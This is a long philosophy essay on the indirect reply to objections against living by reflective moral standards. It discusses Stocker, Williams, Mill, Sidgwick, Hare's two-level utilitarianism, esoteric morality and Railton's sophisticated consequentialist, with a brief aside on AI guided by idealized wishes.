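# Can reflection endorse spontaneity? The indirect reply to objections against reflective ideals

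## The objection to living by reflection, and the indirect reply

Moral philosophers have long recommended that people test their lives by thinking them over. A person steps back from her current feelings and asks whether her way of living, her motives or a particular act passes some test. She might ask whether the act does the most good, as in consequentialism, the view that right and wrong depend only on how much good results. She might ask whether it respects a duty, or whether she would still want something if she knew more. A reflective standard is any such test that a person would apply when informed, calm and thinking carefully.

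Critics think that people who live by reflection lose something, because love, friendship, play and impulse seem to depend on unreflective dispositions, which are settled tendencies to feel and act in certain ways without deliberating. A parent's love is the usual example. Critics often call this loss alienation, meaning that the way a person thinks about her feelings, her commitments or other people cuts her off from them.

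The best-known answer is the indirect reply, which goes back to John Stuart Mill and Henry Sidgwick in the nineteenth century. On this view, someone who applies a reflective standard can approve of acting without applying it. For example, someone who thought carefully about parental love could conclude that parents should love their children and mostly not think carefully about it. Philosophers still disagree about whether this answer works, partly because they do not always have the same objection in mind.

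### The visitor and the husband

The argument relies heavily on two examples from 1976. In *The schizophrenia of modern ethical theories*, the philosopher Michael Stocker (1976) asks the reader to imagine being in hospital, bored and restless after a long illness, when a man called Smith visits yet again, having crossed the whole town to do so. You thank him warmly, and he protests that he only ever tries to do his duty, or what he thinks is best. At first this sounds like modesty, but as you talk it becomes clear that Smith means it literally. HePcame because a good Christian or a good communist ought to, or because he knows nobody who needs cheering up more and is easier to cheer, not because you are his friend.

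In a blunter version from Chappell (2023), *The Alienation Objection*, the visitor explains that he worked out where he could do the most good and that the soup kitchen already had enough staff. Chappell adds that a tactful visitor would keep this to himself, but that even thinking it seems bad enough.

The other example concerns a man who can save only one of two people in equal danger, one of whom is his wife. Charles Fried, an American legal philosopher, raised it in *An Anatomy of Values* (1970) as a difficulty for his own impartial principles. It would be absurd to make the man toss a coin, and Fried wanted to explain why he need not. Bernard Williams, in *Persons, character and morality* (1976), objected to the demand for an explanation. He argued that a husband who thinks that this is his wife, and also that a man may save his wife in such situations, has had "one thought too many".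 His wife might have hoped that the first thought would be enough.

Smith and the husband both do the right thing, and the objection is to how they decide to do it. It applies to more than consequentialists, since Smith may well be reasoning from duty. In *Filtering Friendship through Phronesis*, Kristjánsson reports Williams's charge that duty-based and consequentialist theories both require a decision procedure that puts a "fetishising filter" in front of natural moral motivation.

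### Four objections

Readers have drawn at least four separate complaints from cases like these.

The interference objection is that reflecting while acting can spoil the act. A man who monitors his own tenderness is no longer paying attention to his wife, and a joke vetted before it is told usually falls flat. The objection would not apply if the reflection could happen at another time or did not detract from the act.

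The motive objection holds that an act someone does for a general moral reason is not an act of love, whatever she is thinking at the time. Suppose Smith decided on Monday that he had a duty to visit you, and was absorbed in the conversation when he came on Thursday. On this view, he still came out of duty rather than for your sake.

Now suppose that Smith visits out of plain affection, but would end the friendship if he concluded on reflection that he should. According to the condition objection, his love is not full love, because it lasts only as long as he does not reach that conclusion.

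People who press the authority objection ask why the calm, deliberating version of a person should have the final say over the version who is in love, laughing, or grieving. For them, a favourable verdict from the reflective self is as irrelevant as a hostile one.

Woodcock (2010), in *Moral Schizophrenia and the Paradox of Friendship*, points out that Williams objects to a specific kind of thought, not to the number of thoughts. The thought has no place in a man's dealings with someone he loves, and it would be just as unwelcome if the husband had an hour to spare. The rescue case makes it easy to confuse interference with motive, because any extra thought in an emergency looks like a delay. Susan Wolf has since argued that the thought can be one too many even in a quiet moment. Woodcock also notes that Stocker himself refused to treat spontaneity as the mark of friendship. A person can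 act without deliberating to keep a friendship going and still not be acting for the friend.

Stocker's argument supports the motive objection, and it is more careful than the hospital story suggests. The paper, which later appeared in French as *La schizophrénie des théories éthiques contemporaines* (2008), starts from an egoist who wants only his own pleasure. Love and friendship are among the greatest pleasures, so he has good reason to want them. He can arrange the conversations, the meals, the films and the sex. But loving someone means caring about her as a final end, and he does not act for her sake if he ultimately acts for his own pleasure. She is also replaceable, because anything else with the same effects on him would serve as well.

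Stocker then turns from the egoist, who seeks her own pleasure, to the utilitarian, who seeks everyone's. If the utilitarian's actual motive is the balance of pleasure over pain, she treats the person she supposedly loves as one source of pleasure among many. Stocker thinks G. E. Moore's view has the same problem, even though Moore counted friendship as good in itself. If you keep up a love affair for the sake of the good, then skiing or writing poetry could replace it whenever either produced as much good. If you keep it up for the sake of the particular good that is love, then your beloved could be replaced by anyone with whom you could have as much of that good. In both cases, you aren't continuing the affair for the sake of the person you love. Stocker concludes that people who live by modern ethical theories must choose between a life poor in love and a split between their motives and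 the reasons they accept. He calls this split schizophrenia, though he doesn't mean the illness.

The argument assumes that people ought to be able to take a theory's reasons as their own motives. The indirect reply denies this, while Chappell accepts it and disputes the argument's account of utilitarianism. On his account, overall well-being matters only because each individual matters, so "the general good" is shorthand for a very long list of particular people. A utilitarian can then visit her friend in the hospital for exactly the right reason, that it will cheer her friend up, and can accept that reason in theory as well as in practice. She will still have stronger reason to go elsewhere if others need her more. Chappell admits that this helps little with hobbies and sports, which do not plausibly matter in themselves, and for those he relies on the indirect reply.

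### The romantic position

The authority objection draws on an older and broader view that spontaneous feeling has a worth that does not come from reflection and that reflection is not fit to judge. Wordsworth supplied a slogan for this view, "We murder to dissect," in "The Tables Turned" (1798).

The objection rests on two claims. The first is about where worth comes from. A mother's delight in her child is good before anyone examines it, and if careful reasoning led to the conclusion that it was worthless, most people would look for the mistake in the reasoning. The second is about competence. Calm reflection is a particular state of mind, as infatuation is, and it has its own blind spots. Calm people attend to what they can put into words and compare, but much of what matters in loving a particular person is hard to make out once the feeling has gone, so the reflective self may be a poor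 judge of a love affair.

The romantic can accept that some spontaneous impulses, such as rage, are bad. She can say that the proper check on a bad feeling is often a better feeling, such as pity, and that reflective conviction is not reliably the kinder guide. Stocker remarks, in a different argument, that the world would have been far better off if Eichmann had not been moved to do what he thought he ought to do. But in the same passage Stocker also gives an example that favors the other side: he thinks everyone is safer when self-important despots feel constrained by their moral education.

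Williams held a more restrained version of the view. In *Utilitarianism* (1973), a debate with the utilitarian J. J. C. Smart, he writes that very often "we just act", as a possibly confused result of the situation we are in. He suspects that this is very often "an exceedingly good thing". He thinks the standpoint of eternity, from which philosophers keep urging people to look at the world, is a bad one for most human purposes.

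The dispute matters for plans to guide an AI by people's idealized wishes, meaning what they would want if they knew more and thought more clearly. Eliezer Yudkowsky's coherent extrapolated volition, proposed in 2004, is one example. If the reflective self is a poor judge of love and impulse, an AI that acted on that self's wishes could damage both even while working as designed. But if the indirect reply holds, the reflective self might want the AI not to interfere with either.

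### Aiming at something else

The indirect reply grew out of an observation about happiness that Mill describes in his *Autobiography* (1873). His father had raised him to be a reformer, and in the autumn of 1826, aged twenty, he asked himself whether he would be happy if every change he hoped for came about at once. He answered no, and sank into a long depression. He had, in effect, experienced the problem that the interference objection describes, since he partly blamed his training in analysis, a habit he thought wears feelings away when a person cultivates nothing else alongside it.

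Mill recovered, with some help from Wordsworth's poems, and still held that happiness was the test of conduct and the goal of life. But he changed his view of how people become happy. "Ask yourself whether you are happy," he wrote, "and you cease to be so." He now thought that people are happy only when they fix their minds on something other than their own happiness, such as the happiness of others or an art they pursue for its own sake, and that happiness then comes to them along the way.

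Sidgwick called this the fundamental paradox of hedonism. In *The Methods of Ethics* (1874) he writes that the impulse towards pleasure, "if too predominant, defeats its own aim". A huntsman who keeps thinking about his own enjoyment never quite feels the excitement of the chase, and a scholar gets the full pleasure of study only if curiosity makes her forget herself. The qualification "too predominant" matters, because Sidgwick did not think that the paradox refuted the pursuit of pleasure. Someone who sees the danger can put the aim out of mind during the chase and come back to it later. Mill's evidence comes from one life, and Sidgwick's from ordinary observation. That is enough to show that the effect is real for some people and some pleasures, but not how far it extends.

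Sidgwick then made the same argument about morality. Utilitarianism, the form of consequentialism that measures good by happiness or well-being, takes universal happiness as its standard, but he argued that this does not make universal benevolence the only right motive or always the best one. The standard by which we judge an act need not be "the end at which we consciously aim". If people bring about more happiness when they often act from affection or love of their work, a utilitarian has utilitarian grounds for wanting them to do so. Mill had made a similar point in *Utilitarianism* (1861), where he says that people do ninety-nine hundredths of what they do from motives other than duty, and rightly so, if the rule of duty does not condemn it.

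Philosophers now express this point by distinguishing a criterion of rightness from a decision procedure. A criterion of rightness is what makes an act right, whether or not the agent thinks about it, while a decision procedure is how the agent actually decides what to do. Woodcock credits R. E. Bales's 1971 paper on act-utilitarianism with the most succinct modern statement of the difference. Chappell illustrates the distinction with insomnia. A man may need sleep, but lying in bed dwelling on how much he needs it is a poor way to fall asleep.

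A utilitarian who adopts a rule of thumb, such as never breaking a promise, changes her method but keeps her goal. She still wants the greatest general happiness, and the rule saves her time or protects her from miscalculation. If she comes to love a friend, she acquires a new goal, because she wants the friend to flourish for the friend's own sake. Chappell rightly treats this as a further step than the usual separation of criterion and procedure. A rule of thumb would not help Smith, who would then be visiting the sick by rule, so an answer to Stocker needs someone with the new goal.

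### The reply in premises

Put together, the indirect reply runs like this.

1. A person can apply a reflective standard to dispositions and whole lives as well as to single acts.
2. A life can meet the standard even if the person who lives it seldom applies the standard.
3. Some goods, among them love, friendship and absorbed enjoyment, exist only where people act from unreflective dispositions, and people who try to secure these goods by applying a standard as they act lose some or all of them.
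4. A person who was informed, calm and thinking carefully would prefer a life with these goods, including the mistakes that unreflective people make, to a life of constant checking without them.
5. So a reflective standard approves of people who have such dispositions and who act from them without applying the standard.

The first two premises are Sidgwick's point about criteria and motives. The third is mostly a claim about human psychology, and a critic who presses the interference objection supplies it, because the more damage reflection does, the stronger the reflective case for doing less of it. The fourth premise is a judgement of value, and someone who presses the authority objection will ask why the preferences of that calm and careful person should settle anything. Someone who presses the condition objection accepts that the standard approves of love, but asks what would happen to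 that love if the standard didn't approve.

In the hospital case, the argument favours a visitor who crosses town because he has missed you. He may have no view about moral theory, and if he has one, it did not motivate his visit.

Philip Pettit and Geoffrey Brennan later introduced two terms that sharpen the third premise, and Woodcock uses them. A good is calculatively elusive if people can get it only through an unreflective disposition, not by direct calculation. It is also calculatively vulnerable if it disappears when part of the mind monitors that disposition. The reply can leave more reflection in place when a good is merely elusive, because a person can act from affection while still loosely monitoring how things are going. Even slight monitoring harms a vulnerable good, and Woodcock thinks that only vulnerability creates a special psychological burden. He takes real friendship to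 be both elusive and vulnerable.

### Early doubts about indirection

Stocker anticipates this reply. He grants that a sensible egoist might adopt a policy of forgetting that he is an egoist and come to care about other people for their own sake. But the egoist would then have to give up conscious control, and it is hard to see how he would check whether he was still getting enough pleasure. Stocker imagines a mental alarm clock that periodically reminds him that he is an egoist so that he can check. Stocker allows that a person might manage this, but he does not think it sounds like a satisfying life, since it is hard enough to have a personality hidden from others without having one hidden from oneself.

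Stocker also doubts that indirection suits the subject. Perhaps everyone grows richer when each person pursues his own gain and nobody pursues the general wealth, but an economy involves a great many people. When someone does something for her child or parent, her motive and her reason both concern that person, and she needs no indirect strategy. A defender of an indirect theory would in any case need a second theory to explain which motives go with which acts and why they lead to the real goal. Stocker's harshest claim is that once people believe love needs a justification from beyond itself, they can keep loving only through something close to self-deception. This claim relies on a strong sense of "needs", since a woman can believe that her friendships do the world good without believing that they would otherwise be worthless.

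Williams had made a broader complaint three years earlier, in his 1973 debate with Smart. Smart held that an act is right if it has the best consequences, but he also wanted to praise spontaneity. He thought he could do both because, following Sidgwick, he took his theory to be about the justification of acts and not about people's motives. Williams argues that the theory can't be kept separate from how people decide. Every utilitarian, he observes, can assess rules, institutions and characters by their effects, so Smart's direct utilitarianism is distinctive only in its account of which acts are right. Utilitarians care much more about what to do next than about blame for past acts, so he concludes that the use of knowing which acts are right must lie in deciding what to do. If so, Smart's criterion of rightness becomes a decision procedure that tells people to ask, when they decide, which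 act has the best consequences.

If that is correct, a utilitarian of Smart's kind has to be wary of spontaneity. Each step towards it makes him less likely to do what he regards as right, unless an invisible hand guides unreflective people to good results or calculation is itself harmful in the cases at issue. Williams adds drily that if spontaneity turns out to be useful, "doubtless we can organize some spontaneity". He argues that nobody can really have this sort of quality while also reassuring himself that it leads him to act for the best. The doubtful step is the claim that a utilitarian cares which acts are right only at the moment of decision. People also ask which acts are right when they bring up children or reflect on what sort of person to become.

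A utilitarian can accept the argument and retreat, no longer telling people how to decide and asking only that the world contain whatever habits of thought have the best effects. Williams sees nothing to stop this retreat once it has begun, and he gives reasons to think that the best habits would be largely non-utilitarian. People prize many non-utilitarian qualities in one another, and their happiness depends on those qualities. A strict utilitarian must also always take the least bad step that will prevent the worst outcome, so an opponent who knows this can keep raising the stakes and force him to escalate in turn. A society limits conflict better if its members are firmly disposed not to respond in that way, and they acquire this disposition by being brought up not to see situations in utilitarian terms.

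Williams accepts that these are utilitarian arguments, and says they establish that "utilitarianism's fate is to usher itself from the scene". Philosophers would now call such a theory self-effacing, meaning that by its own standard, people should not use it, or even believe it. Williams holds that if all that remains is the demand that people think in whatever way is for the best, with nothing settled about what that way is, the remainder does not deserve the name of utilitarianism. The same worry can arise for any reflective standard whose defenders answer every complaint about reflection by recommending less of it. Williams leaves the reader to discuss whether the result shows that utilitarianism is unacceptable, "or merely that no one ought to accept it".

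## 1981: Hare's two levels of moral thinking

R. M. Hare, a moral philosopher at Oxford, agreed with Williams that people usually do better when they don't think like utilitarians. But he thought they still need utilitarianism to work out which principles and feelings to have. He set out the idea in an essay, "Ethical Theory and Utilitarianism" (1976), which Sen and Williams reprinted in *Utilitarianism and beyond* (1982) alongside their own criticism of it. He developed the idea in a 1978 lecture and then at book length in *Moral Thinking* (1981).

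### The archangel and the prole

In *Moral Conflicts*, Hare (1978) imagines returning to West Berlin with a young woman hidden in his luggage. Her father has already escaped from East Germany, and the police there will put pressure on her if they catch her. A guard asks what is in the trunk, and Hare lies. He is quite sure that he ought to lie, but he still feels guilty and thinks he would be a morally worse man if he didn't.

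The guilt belongs to what Hare calls the intuitive level of moral thinking. People think at this level when they rely on what upbringing and experience have taught them, such as that lying is wrong, without working it out again. Hare mostly calls these lessons prima facie principles, but also dispositions, motivations and intuitions, and he doesn't much mind which word the reader prefers. He objects to "rules of thumb", however, because a navigator feels no compunction about departing from one, whereas well-brought-up people can break their moral principles only with great repugnance.

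These principles have to be fairly simple so that people can learn them and so that each one can cover many situations that differ in detail. Hare compares someone who decides every moral question from scratch to a driver who has forgotten everything she learned and has to work out at each moment what to do with the wheel and the brake. Firm principles also protect people from self-serving reasoning. A man in trouble easily convinces himself that a lie would do him a great deal of good and harm others very little. Hare calls this "cooking" one's moral thinking.

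Intuitions can't settle every question, though. In Hare's example, he has promised his children a picnic on the river when an old friend from Australia turns up in Oxford for the afternoon, hoping for a tour of the colleges. He feels that he ought to do both. To decide, he needs critical thinking, which doesn't appeal to moral intuitions. A critical thinker asks what she could prescribe for every situation exactly like this one, whichever person in it she turned out to be. In the 1976 essay, Hare borrows a device from C. I. Lewis and has her imagine occupying everyone's position in turn, in random order. She then has to give equal weight to everyone's desires, and Hare concludes that she will choose whatever satisfies them best overall. An act-utilitarian, who judges each act by its results, would choose the same thing. The desires that count are those people would have if fully informed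 and unconfused, so the thinker reflects and also considers what other people would want on reflection.

Hare describes two extreme characters to show why people need both levels. The archangel has superhuman knowledge, thinks instantly and has no human weaknesses. He can think critically on every occasion, so he doesn't need good dispositions. The prole, whom Hare names after the underclass in Orwell's *1984*, can't think critically even when he has plenty of time, so he must get his principles from others. Hare says everyone resembles both characters, to different degrees and at different times. Nobody could have chosen the principles that proles live by if everyone were a prole. Ordinary people who tried to be archangels all day would often get things wrong, because they lack the time, information and self-control.

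### Choosing principles by the effects of accepting them

Critical thinkers choose principles by their acceptance utility. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Richard Mervyn Hare* distinguishes this from observance utility, the good that comes of people actually doing what a principle requires. Acceptance utility is roughly the good that comes of their intending to do it, including the effects of their mistakes and excuses. Suppose one principle permits adultery when a marriage is breaking up anyway, and another forbids it outright. The permissive principle might do more good if people applied it accurately. But if would-be adulterers are good at persuading themselves that a marriage is over, people may do better to accept the simple prohibition.

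For Hare, the best principles are those whose acceptance brings people's actions closest to what an archangel would do. A critical thinker chooses them by weighing how much good or harm a principle would do in each kind of case against how often that kind of case comes up. Hare's example is seat belts. If wearing one reduces the risk of injury in 95 percent of severe collisions and increases it in 5 percent, it is rational to wear one, however vividly someone describes a driver whose belt trapped him in a burning car.

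He makes the same complaint about philosophers who argue against utilitarianism using the example of a sheriff who can do the most good by hanging an innocent man without anyone ever finding out. Decent people recoil from the hanging, and Hare thinks they should, because this reaction serves them well in the situations they actually face. Thomas Nagel, who reviewed *Moral Thinking* in the London Review of Books, agrees with him on this point and thinks it very unlikely that Hare's kind of utilitarianism would justify obvious atrocities in practice.

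In the 1976 essay, Hare gives three uses for critical thinking. People need it when their principles conflict and, more rarely, when a case is so unusual that they doubt their principles fit it. They need it most for choosing which principles to teach and live by. They can do that in what he calls "a cool hour", when they have time and aren't tempted to argue for their own interests. He says philosophy can't determine when someone should move up to critical thinking, because that depends on how far she can trust herself. He suspects he is too ready to let his own principles slip.

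This is candid, but the temptation that spoils a man's critical thinking also spoils his judgement about whether his case is unusual enough to need it. Someone contemplating an affair, for example, will probably convince himself that his marriage is unusual. So Hare needs people to be reluctant to move up to critical thinking, and their upbringing has to instil that reluctance along with the principles.

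With that addition, the model answers most of the interference objection. A man comforting his wife doesn't need to think critically while he does it, and on Hare's view he usually shouldn't. The rest of the objection concerns goods that Pettit and Brennan would call calculatively vulnerable. If even a faint readiness to step back spoils a friendship, it doesn't help much that a friend rarely does so.

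### A mother's partiality

To try the method on parental love, suppose critical thinkers are deciding how to bring up the next generation of parents. They could try to make these parents care equally about all children, or encourage them to care most about their own.

Much of what a small child needs comes from one or two people who know her well and are there every night. If every adult cared equally about every child, each child would have an enormous number of people slightly concerned about her and perhaps nobody who got up for her at night. Partiality is also easy to instil, since most parents are already inclined to it. Suppose, using invented numbers, that perfectly impartial parents would produce 100 units of good and perfectly partial ones 90. Suppose also that an upbringing in impartiality mostly produces half-hearted parents, who manage 50, while an upbringing in partiality produces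 parents who manage 80. Impartiality then has the higher observance utility, but partiality has the higher acceptance utility, so the critical thinkers should choose partiality. They would limit it, since some parents will cheat or bully on their children's behalf, and would also teach fairness and a readiness to help in an emergency.

Suppose a mother raised by critical thinkers has a daughter with a mild fever who wants company. She sits on the bed and reads to her, without thinking of a lonely child in the local hospital who might get more out of the same hour. An archangel who considered only that hour might send her to the hospital. Critical thinkers deciding how to raise future parents can still be glad that she stays, because a mother who found it easy to leave would probably be a worse mother in other ways.

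Then a neighbour bangs on the door. His son can't breathe, and she has the only car. Two of her principles now conflict, so she has to think critically, if only briefly. Her daughter will be miserable for an hour if she leaves, but the boy may die if she doesn't. She drives the boy to the hospital and feels terrible about leaving her daughter. Hare would think well of her for feeling that way.

She might also find that she can't leave. Hare considers a man who could have known that he ought, just this once, to let down his closest friend, but who can't bring himself to do it. Hare thinks the act is good because of the man's excellent motives, although it is also wrong and even irrational. Educators have to accept occasional acts like this, because nobody can shape human nature precisely enough to prevent them. If they taught parents an exception for such cases, parents might apply it in many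 other cases where it did harm.

Whether the model meets the motive objection depends on what the upbringing instils. If the mother reads to her daughter because she accepts a principle that parents should put their own children first, she is in the same position as Stocker's hospital visitor. Hare talks constantly of principles, which suggests this reading, but his argument does not require it. Critical thinkers who want children to flourish have good reason to prefer parents who feel affection for a particular child over parents who hold a principle about children in general, and Hare does say that upbringing instils motivations as well as principles. The model can therefore be read as allowing the mother to act for her daughter's sake.

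Nagel has a different worry about partiality. Hare fits his principles to what ordinary people will accept, and says he might hold himself to stricter ones if he were as saintly as Albert Schweitzer or Mother Teresa. Nagel replies that stricter principles might do more good if people accepted them, and that by excusing himself from them Hare lets his natural partiality override impartial morality. This seems right about some things parents do, such as buying a comfortable child one more luxury when the money could feed another child. It is less convincing about the evening with the fever. If children need a few devoted people, they would be worse off with impartial parents even if the parents embraced impartiality wholeheartedly.

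### Whether one person can think at both levels

Sen and Williams ask where the two kinds of thinking are supposed to take place. The same person might do both at different times, reserving utilitarian reflection for calm moments. They doubt that she could keep this up. Her ideals may bias her when she reflects, and once she has concluded that her dispositions are basically a device for producing good results, she may be unable to keep living by them undisturbed. They treat this as partly an empirical question.

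In a 1988 essay on Hare, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Williams argues that moral responses "constitute a way of seeing the situation" and aren't just a mechanism that tends to produce good outcomes in confusing conditions. The mother sees her daughter as someone who has a special claim on her. From the archangel's point of view, all that matters is how far everyone's preferences are satisfied, and the mother's love is a means to that. Williams thinks nobody can see the situation in both ways at once.

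Hare had anticipated the objection in *Moral Thinking*. He says that a military commander in battle can think at the same time about tactical details, the aim of victory and the principles he learned in training, such as concentrating his forces. The analogy isn't very good, because the commander values concentration of force only as a way to win battles and so loses nothing when he remembers what it is for. The encyclopedia entry similarly objects that the comparison suits rules of thumb, which Hare was careful to distinguish from his principles.

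The Berlin case gives Hare a better answer. At the border he believes that his guilt about lying is a useful product of his upbringing but misplaced on this occasion, and he still feels it. This seems psychologically realistic, and if it is, a person can regard a disposition as a device and still have it. But guilt can persist without the person's agreement. Love may be harder to keep up in this way, because it involves believing that the beloved matters in a way that others do not.

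Beliefs at the two levels may also contradict each other. Suppose a woman believes at the critical level that an act is right if and only if it does the most good, and at the intuitive level that betraying a friend is wrong whatever good it does. If a betrayal would do the most good, she seems committed to thinking it both right and wrong. Levy (1994), in *The Coherence of Two-Level Utilitarianism*, considers the suggestion that she escapes the contradiction because she is never vividly aware of both beliefs at the same time. He says that even if this could be made to work, it would be "a sort of mystification". That is fair, since she would still hold both beliefs.

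Hare doesn't need the suggestion, because on his account a person can hold a prima facie principle and still make exceptions to it in particular cases. The woman therefore doesn't have to believe that every betrayal is wrong. Some of what she has at the intuitive level may not be a belief at all. Levy discusses the problem in terms of tastes. Someone who learns that people evolved to like sugar because it kept their ancestors alive can go on enjoying cake for its taste. This isn't contradictory, because enjoying cake doesn't involve a belief about what cake is for. A mother's tenderness may similarly survive an explanation of its usefulness.

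Her conviction that she has reason to put her daughter first is less like a taste. If she comes to think that the only reason is that the world goes better when parents are convinced of this, she has changed her mind. The change may be smaller than Williams implies, since the archangel still thinks her daughter matters as much as anyone else, though not more. Nagel similarly finds it very implausible that people's revulsion at personal betrayal is just the product of a useful upbringing, and he points out that Hare has to treat the immediacy of the claims of loyalty as a kind of illusion.

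Even if both levels are stable in one person, the condition objection still stands. Critical thinkers chose the mother's disposition and could in principle choose a different one, since Hare expects principles to change as circumstances do. Her love would be slow to change after an unfavourable verdict, because he thinks principles change over generations and says that an adult can't simply abolish the effects of her upbringing and shouldn't wish to. But the condition objection is about whether she would be willing to give up her love, and the two levels don't settle that.

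### Government House

The levels would be easier to keep apart if different people did the two kinds of thinking. A few utilitarians could work out which dispositions are best, and everyone else could have them without knowing why. Sen and Williams call this "Government House utilitarianism", after the residences of British colonial governors. They expect few utilitarians to welcome such an arrangement, but ask what other form an indirect theory could take in a real society.

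Hare denies that he wants to sort people into archangels and proles. In the 1976 essay he imagines an archangel who brings up ordinary children. The archangel gives them good principles but also teaches them to think critically as far as they are able, partly so that they can improve the principles later. A colonial governor with secrets to keep would not teach people to think critically. Still, Hare allows that people who can't select their own principles may have to rely on others they trust to do it, and he suggests that different groups might live by principles of different complexity. So his theory allows some division of labour without requiring anyone to hide anything.

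Other utilitarians have gone further. De Lazari-Radek and Singer (2013), in *Konsekwencjalizm i tajemnica*, the Polish version of a paper first published in English, recall that Sidgwick divided society into enlightened utilitarians, who could live by refined rules with exceptions, and everybody else. Sidgwick thought secrecy could sometimes make an otherwise wrong act right, and that people had better not know this. He concluded that "the doctrine that esoteric morality is expedient should itself be kept esoteric". Cholbi (2020), in *What's Wrong with Esoteric Morality*, defines the term more exactly, calling a moral theory esoteric if its truth would give some people sufficient reason, by the theory's own standards, not to believe it and rely on it in deciding what to do.

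Katarzyna de Lazari-Radek and Peter Singer defend Sidgwick in *Secrecy in consequentialism* (2010). They think consequentialism implies that it is sometimes right to do in secret what it would be wrong to do or recommend openly. They argue that accepting this helps to explain why people should accept consequentialism even though they disapprove of some of its implications. Hare says something similar about disapproval when he defends people's horror at the sheriff. Brad Hooker's reply, *Publicity in morality* (2010), defends the requirement that moral rules be suitable for everyone to know, teach and use in justifying themselves to one another. Philosophers usually associate this requirement with John Rawls. Peter Railton, whose own version of the indirect reply appeared in 1984, had also rejected it.

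De Lazari-Radek and Singer may be right that a theory can be true even if most people shouldn't believe it. But secrecy is an awkward way to defend the indirect reply. If the mother can't be allowed to know the reasons for her love, then someone else approves of her life on reflection, and she might not if she knew those reasons.

### Why critical thinking should have the last word

Hare also argues against the authority objection. People get their intuitions from their upbringing, so it would be circular to rely on those intuitions to decide whether the upbringing was good. He thinks critical thinking avoids this circle because it depends only on the facts, people's desires and the logic of words such as "ought".

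Nagel doesn't believe that logic can establish this much. A libertarian and a socialist can use "ought" in the same sense, agree about the facts and still disagree about taxation, because they disagree about how much liberty and equality matter. He thinks Hare covertly relies on a moral intuition, the one Sidgwick put at the basis of utilitarianism, that I ought not to prefer my own lesser good to the greater good of another. Nagel considers this intuition respectable, but not everyone shares it.

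If he is right, critical thinking also rests on an intuition, and a romantic can ask why that one should outrank the mother's conviction that her daughter comes first. Hare can answer that feelings conflict, within a person and between people, and that somebody has to decide between them. The mother at her front door, with her daughter upstairs and the neighbour's son struggling to breathe, needs to think. But that doesn't mean she has to think like an archangel, since pity for the boy might lead her to the right answer.

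## 1984: Railton's sophisticated consequentialist

Hare left it unclear how a woman could both love her daughter and hold a theory that values that love for its results. The American philosopher Peter Railton took up this problem in *Alienation, Consequentialism, and the Demands of Morality* (1984). He describes a person who does both, tries to explain how that person's motives would have to fit together, and admits that the arrangement has drawbacks.

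### John and Anne

The paper begins with John, who has always seemed a model husband. He is sensitive to his wife Anne's needs and clearly very fond of her. When a friend remarks on this, John explains that people ought to help when they are well placed to do so. He knows Anne better than other people do, so he is the best judge of what she wants, and his affection for her makes helping easy. He adds that marriage would be awful if people didn't look after those they love. The friend suspects that John is being modest, but John is sincere.

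John is more sympathetic than Stocker's hospital visitor, because he feels affection for Anne and mentions it. But he mentions it, along with his knowledge of her tastes, as something that qualifies him to help her. Anne might have hoped that he helped her at least partly for her own sake. Railton thinks "It's Anne" should be able to count directly as a reason. John instead starts from a principle about people in general, and applies it to Anne because she is the person he is best placed to help.

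In a companion example, Helen has supported her friend Lisa through a long depression. When Lisa tries to thank her, Helen says that Lisa deserved it after all Lisa had done for her, and that she will probably ask for the same one day. Helen talks about duty and reciprocity rather than good results, but Lisa may still find the answer chilling. So the problem isn't limited to consequentialism, although Railton mostly discusses it in that context.

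On Railton's account, people can be alienated without noticing it. John may not feel lonely or distressed, and he is not indifferent to Anne. His interest in her is alienated because he looks at her, their marriage and even his own affection from a distance. He normally thinks this way, so his remarks to the friend don't just reflect a philosophical mood.

Railton rejects the idea that reason and feeling are separate parts of the mind and that John lets reason rule. He argues that affection includes ways of perceiving and thinking about someone, which is why some people will doubt that John really loves Anne if he always thinks about her like this. On this view, the division between John's thinking and his feeling is part of what has gone wrong with him, and other people need not be divided in the same way. If Railton is right, the indirect reply has to show that some kinds of thought can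 belong in love, rather than keep thought out of it.

Railton thinks it is too complacent to defend John by saying that morality is impersonal, so nobody can fairly complain when a moral person thinks impersonally. Love, friendship and spontaneous action are among the things that most make life worthwhile, and if a morality conflicted irreconcilably with them, people would have good reason to doubt it. Telling John to give closeness more weight in his decisions wouldn't help much either, because he could give it enormous weight and still look at Anne in the same way.

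More recently, Baker and Maguire, in *The Alienation Objection to Consequentialism*, call an ethical theory alienating if accepting it inhibits a person from participating properly in an ideal such as friendship. In those terms, Railton has to show that someone can accept consequentialism without becoming alienated as John is.

### Winning by caring less about winning

Railton approaches the question through Sidgwick's paradox of hedonism. His main illustration is a competitive tennis player whose obsession with winning keeps him from playing his best. A professional tells him to devote himself to the game and think less about his performance. The player spends a long time learning to do this and comes to enjoy tennis for its own sake. He also plays better, and would have dropped the programme if he hadn't.

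Unlike Stocker's egoist with the mental alarm clock, the tennis player doesn't need to forget anything. He can admit at any time that he wants to win, and he knows that dwelling on it is a bad habit he has worked to lose.

Railton generalises from this case by distinguishing two kinds of hedonism. According to subjective hedonism, a person should decide what to do by working out, whenever possible, which act seems likely to make him happiest, and then do it. On objective hedonism, he should do whatever will in fact make him happiest, even if he has to stop thinking like a hedonist to do it. A sophisticated hedonist aims at the happiest life available to him but isn't committed to subjective hedonism. He might notice that happy people are often loyal to their friends, and try to become loyal himself. Seeming loyal wouldn't be enough, because the people he is copying aren't happy merely from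 looking loyal.

His motives are still hedonistic in that they are subject to what Railton calls a counterfactual condition. He need not act for the sake of happiness, and he may do many things for other people's sake, but he would not act as he does if it were incompatible with leading the happiest life open to him. If his friendships got worse, or he became less happy, he would think again. Railton adds that nobody can guarantee that they will meet this condition, and that people can only try to meet it as fully as possible.

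Railton's example of Ned shows that a goal as large as one's own greatest happiness need not crowd out every other motive. Ned has expensive tastes, a second marriage and children reaching college age, and he needs to make as much money as he can. He uses his money and his working hours only in ways that maximise his return, but he is also doing this for his children. The example is less helpful about friendship than the tennis case, because Ned wants the money largely for the children, whereas the hedonist first took an interest in loyalty because of what it would do for him.

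The paper says little about the psychology of someone who satisfies the counterfactual condition. Chappell (2017), in *Fittingness Objections to Consequentialism*, tries to describe it using the example of Sophie, a sophisticated hedonist. Sophie answers a distraught friend's call at three in the morning because she cares about her friend, even though answering makes her less happy. Her hedonism comes into play only if the friendship as a whole is clearly making her life worse. Chappell thinks that if she had an overriding desire for whatever dispositions would make her happiest, she would just be a different kind of maximiser. So he takes the condition to describe a mechanism that shapes her desires without her conscious choice and never directly moves her to act.

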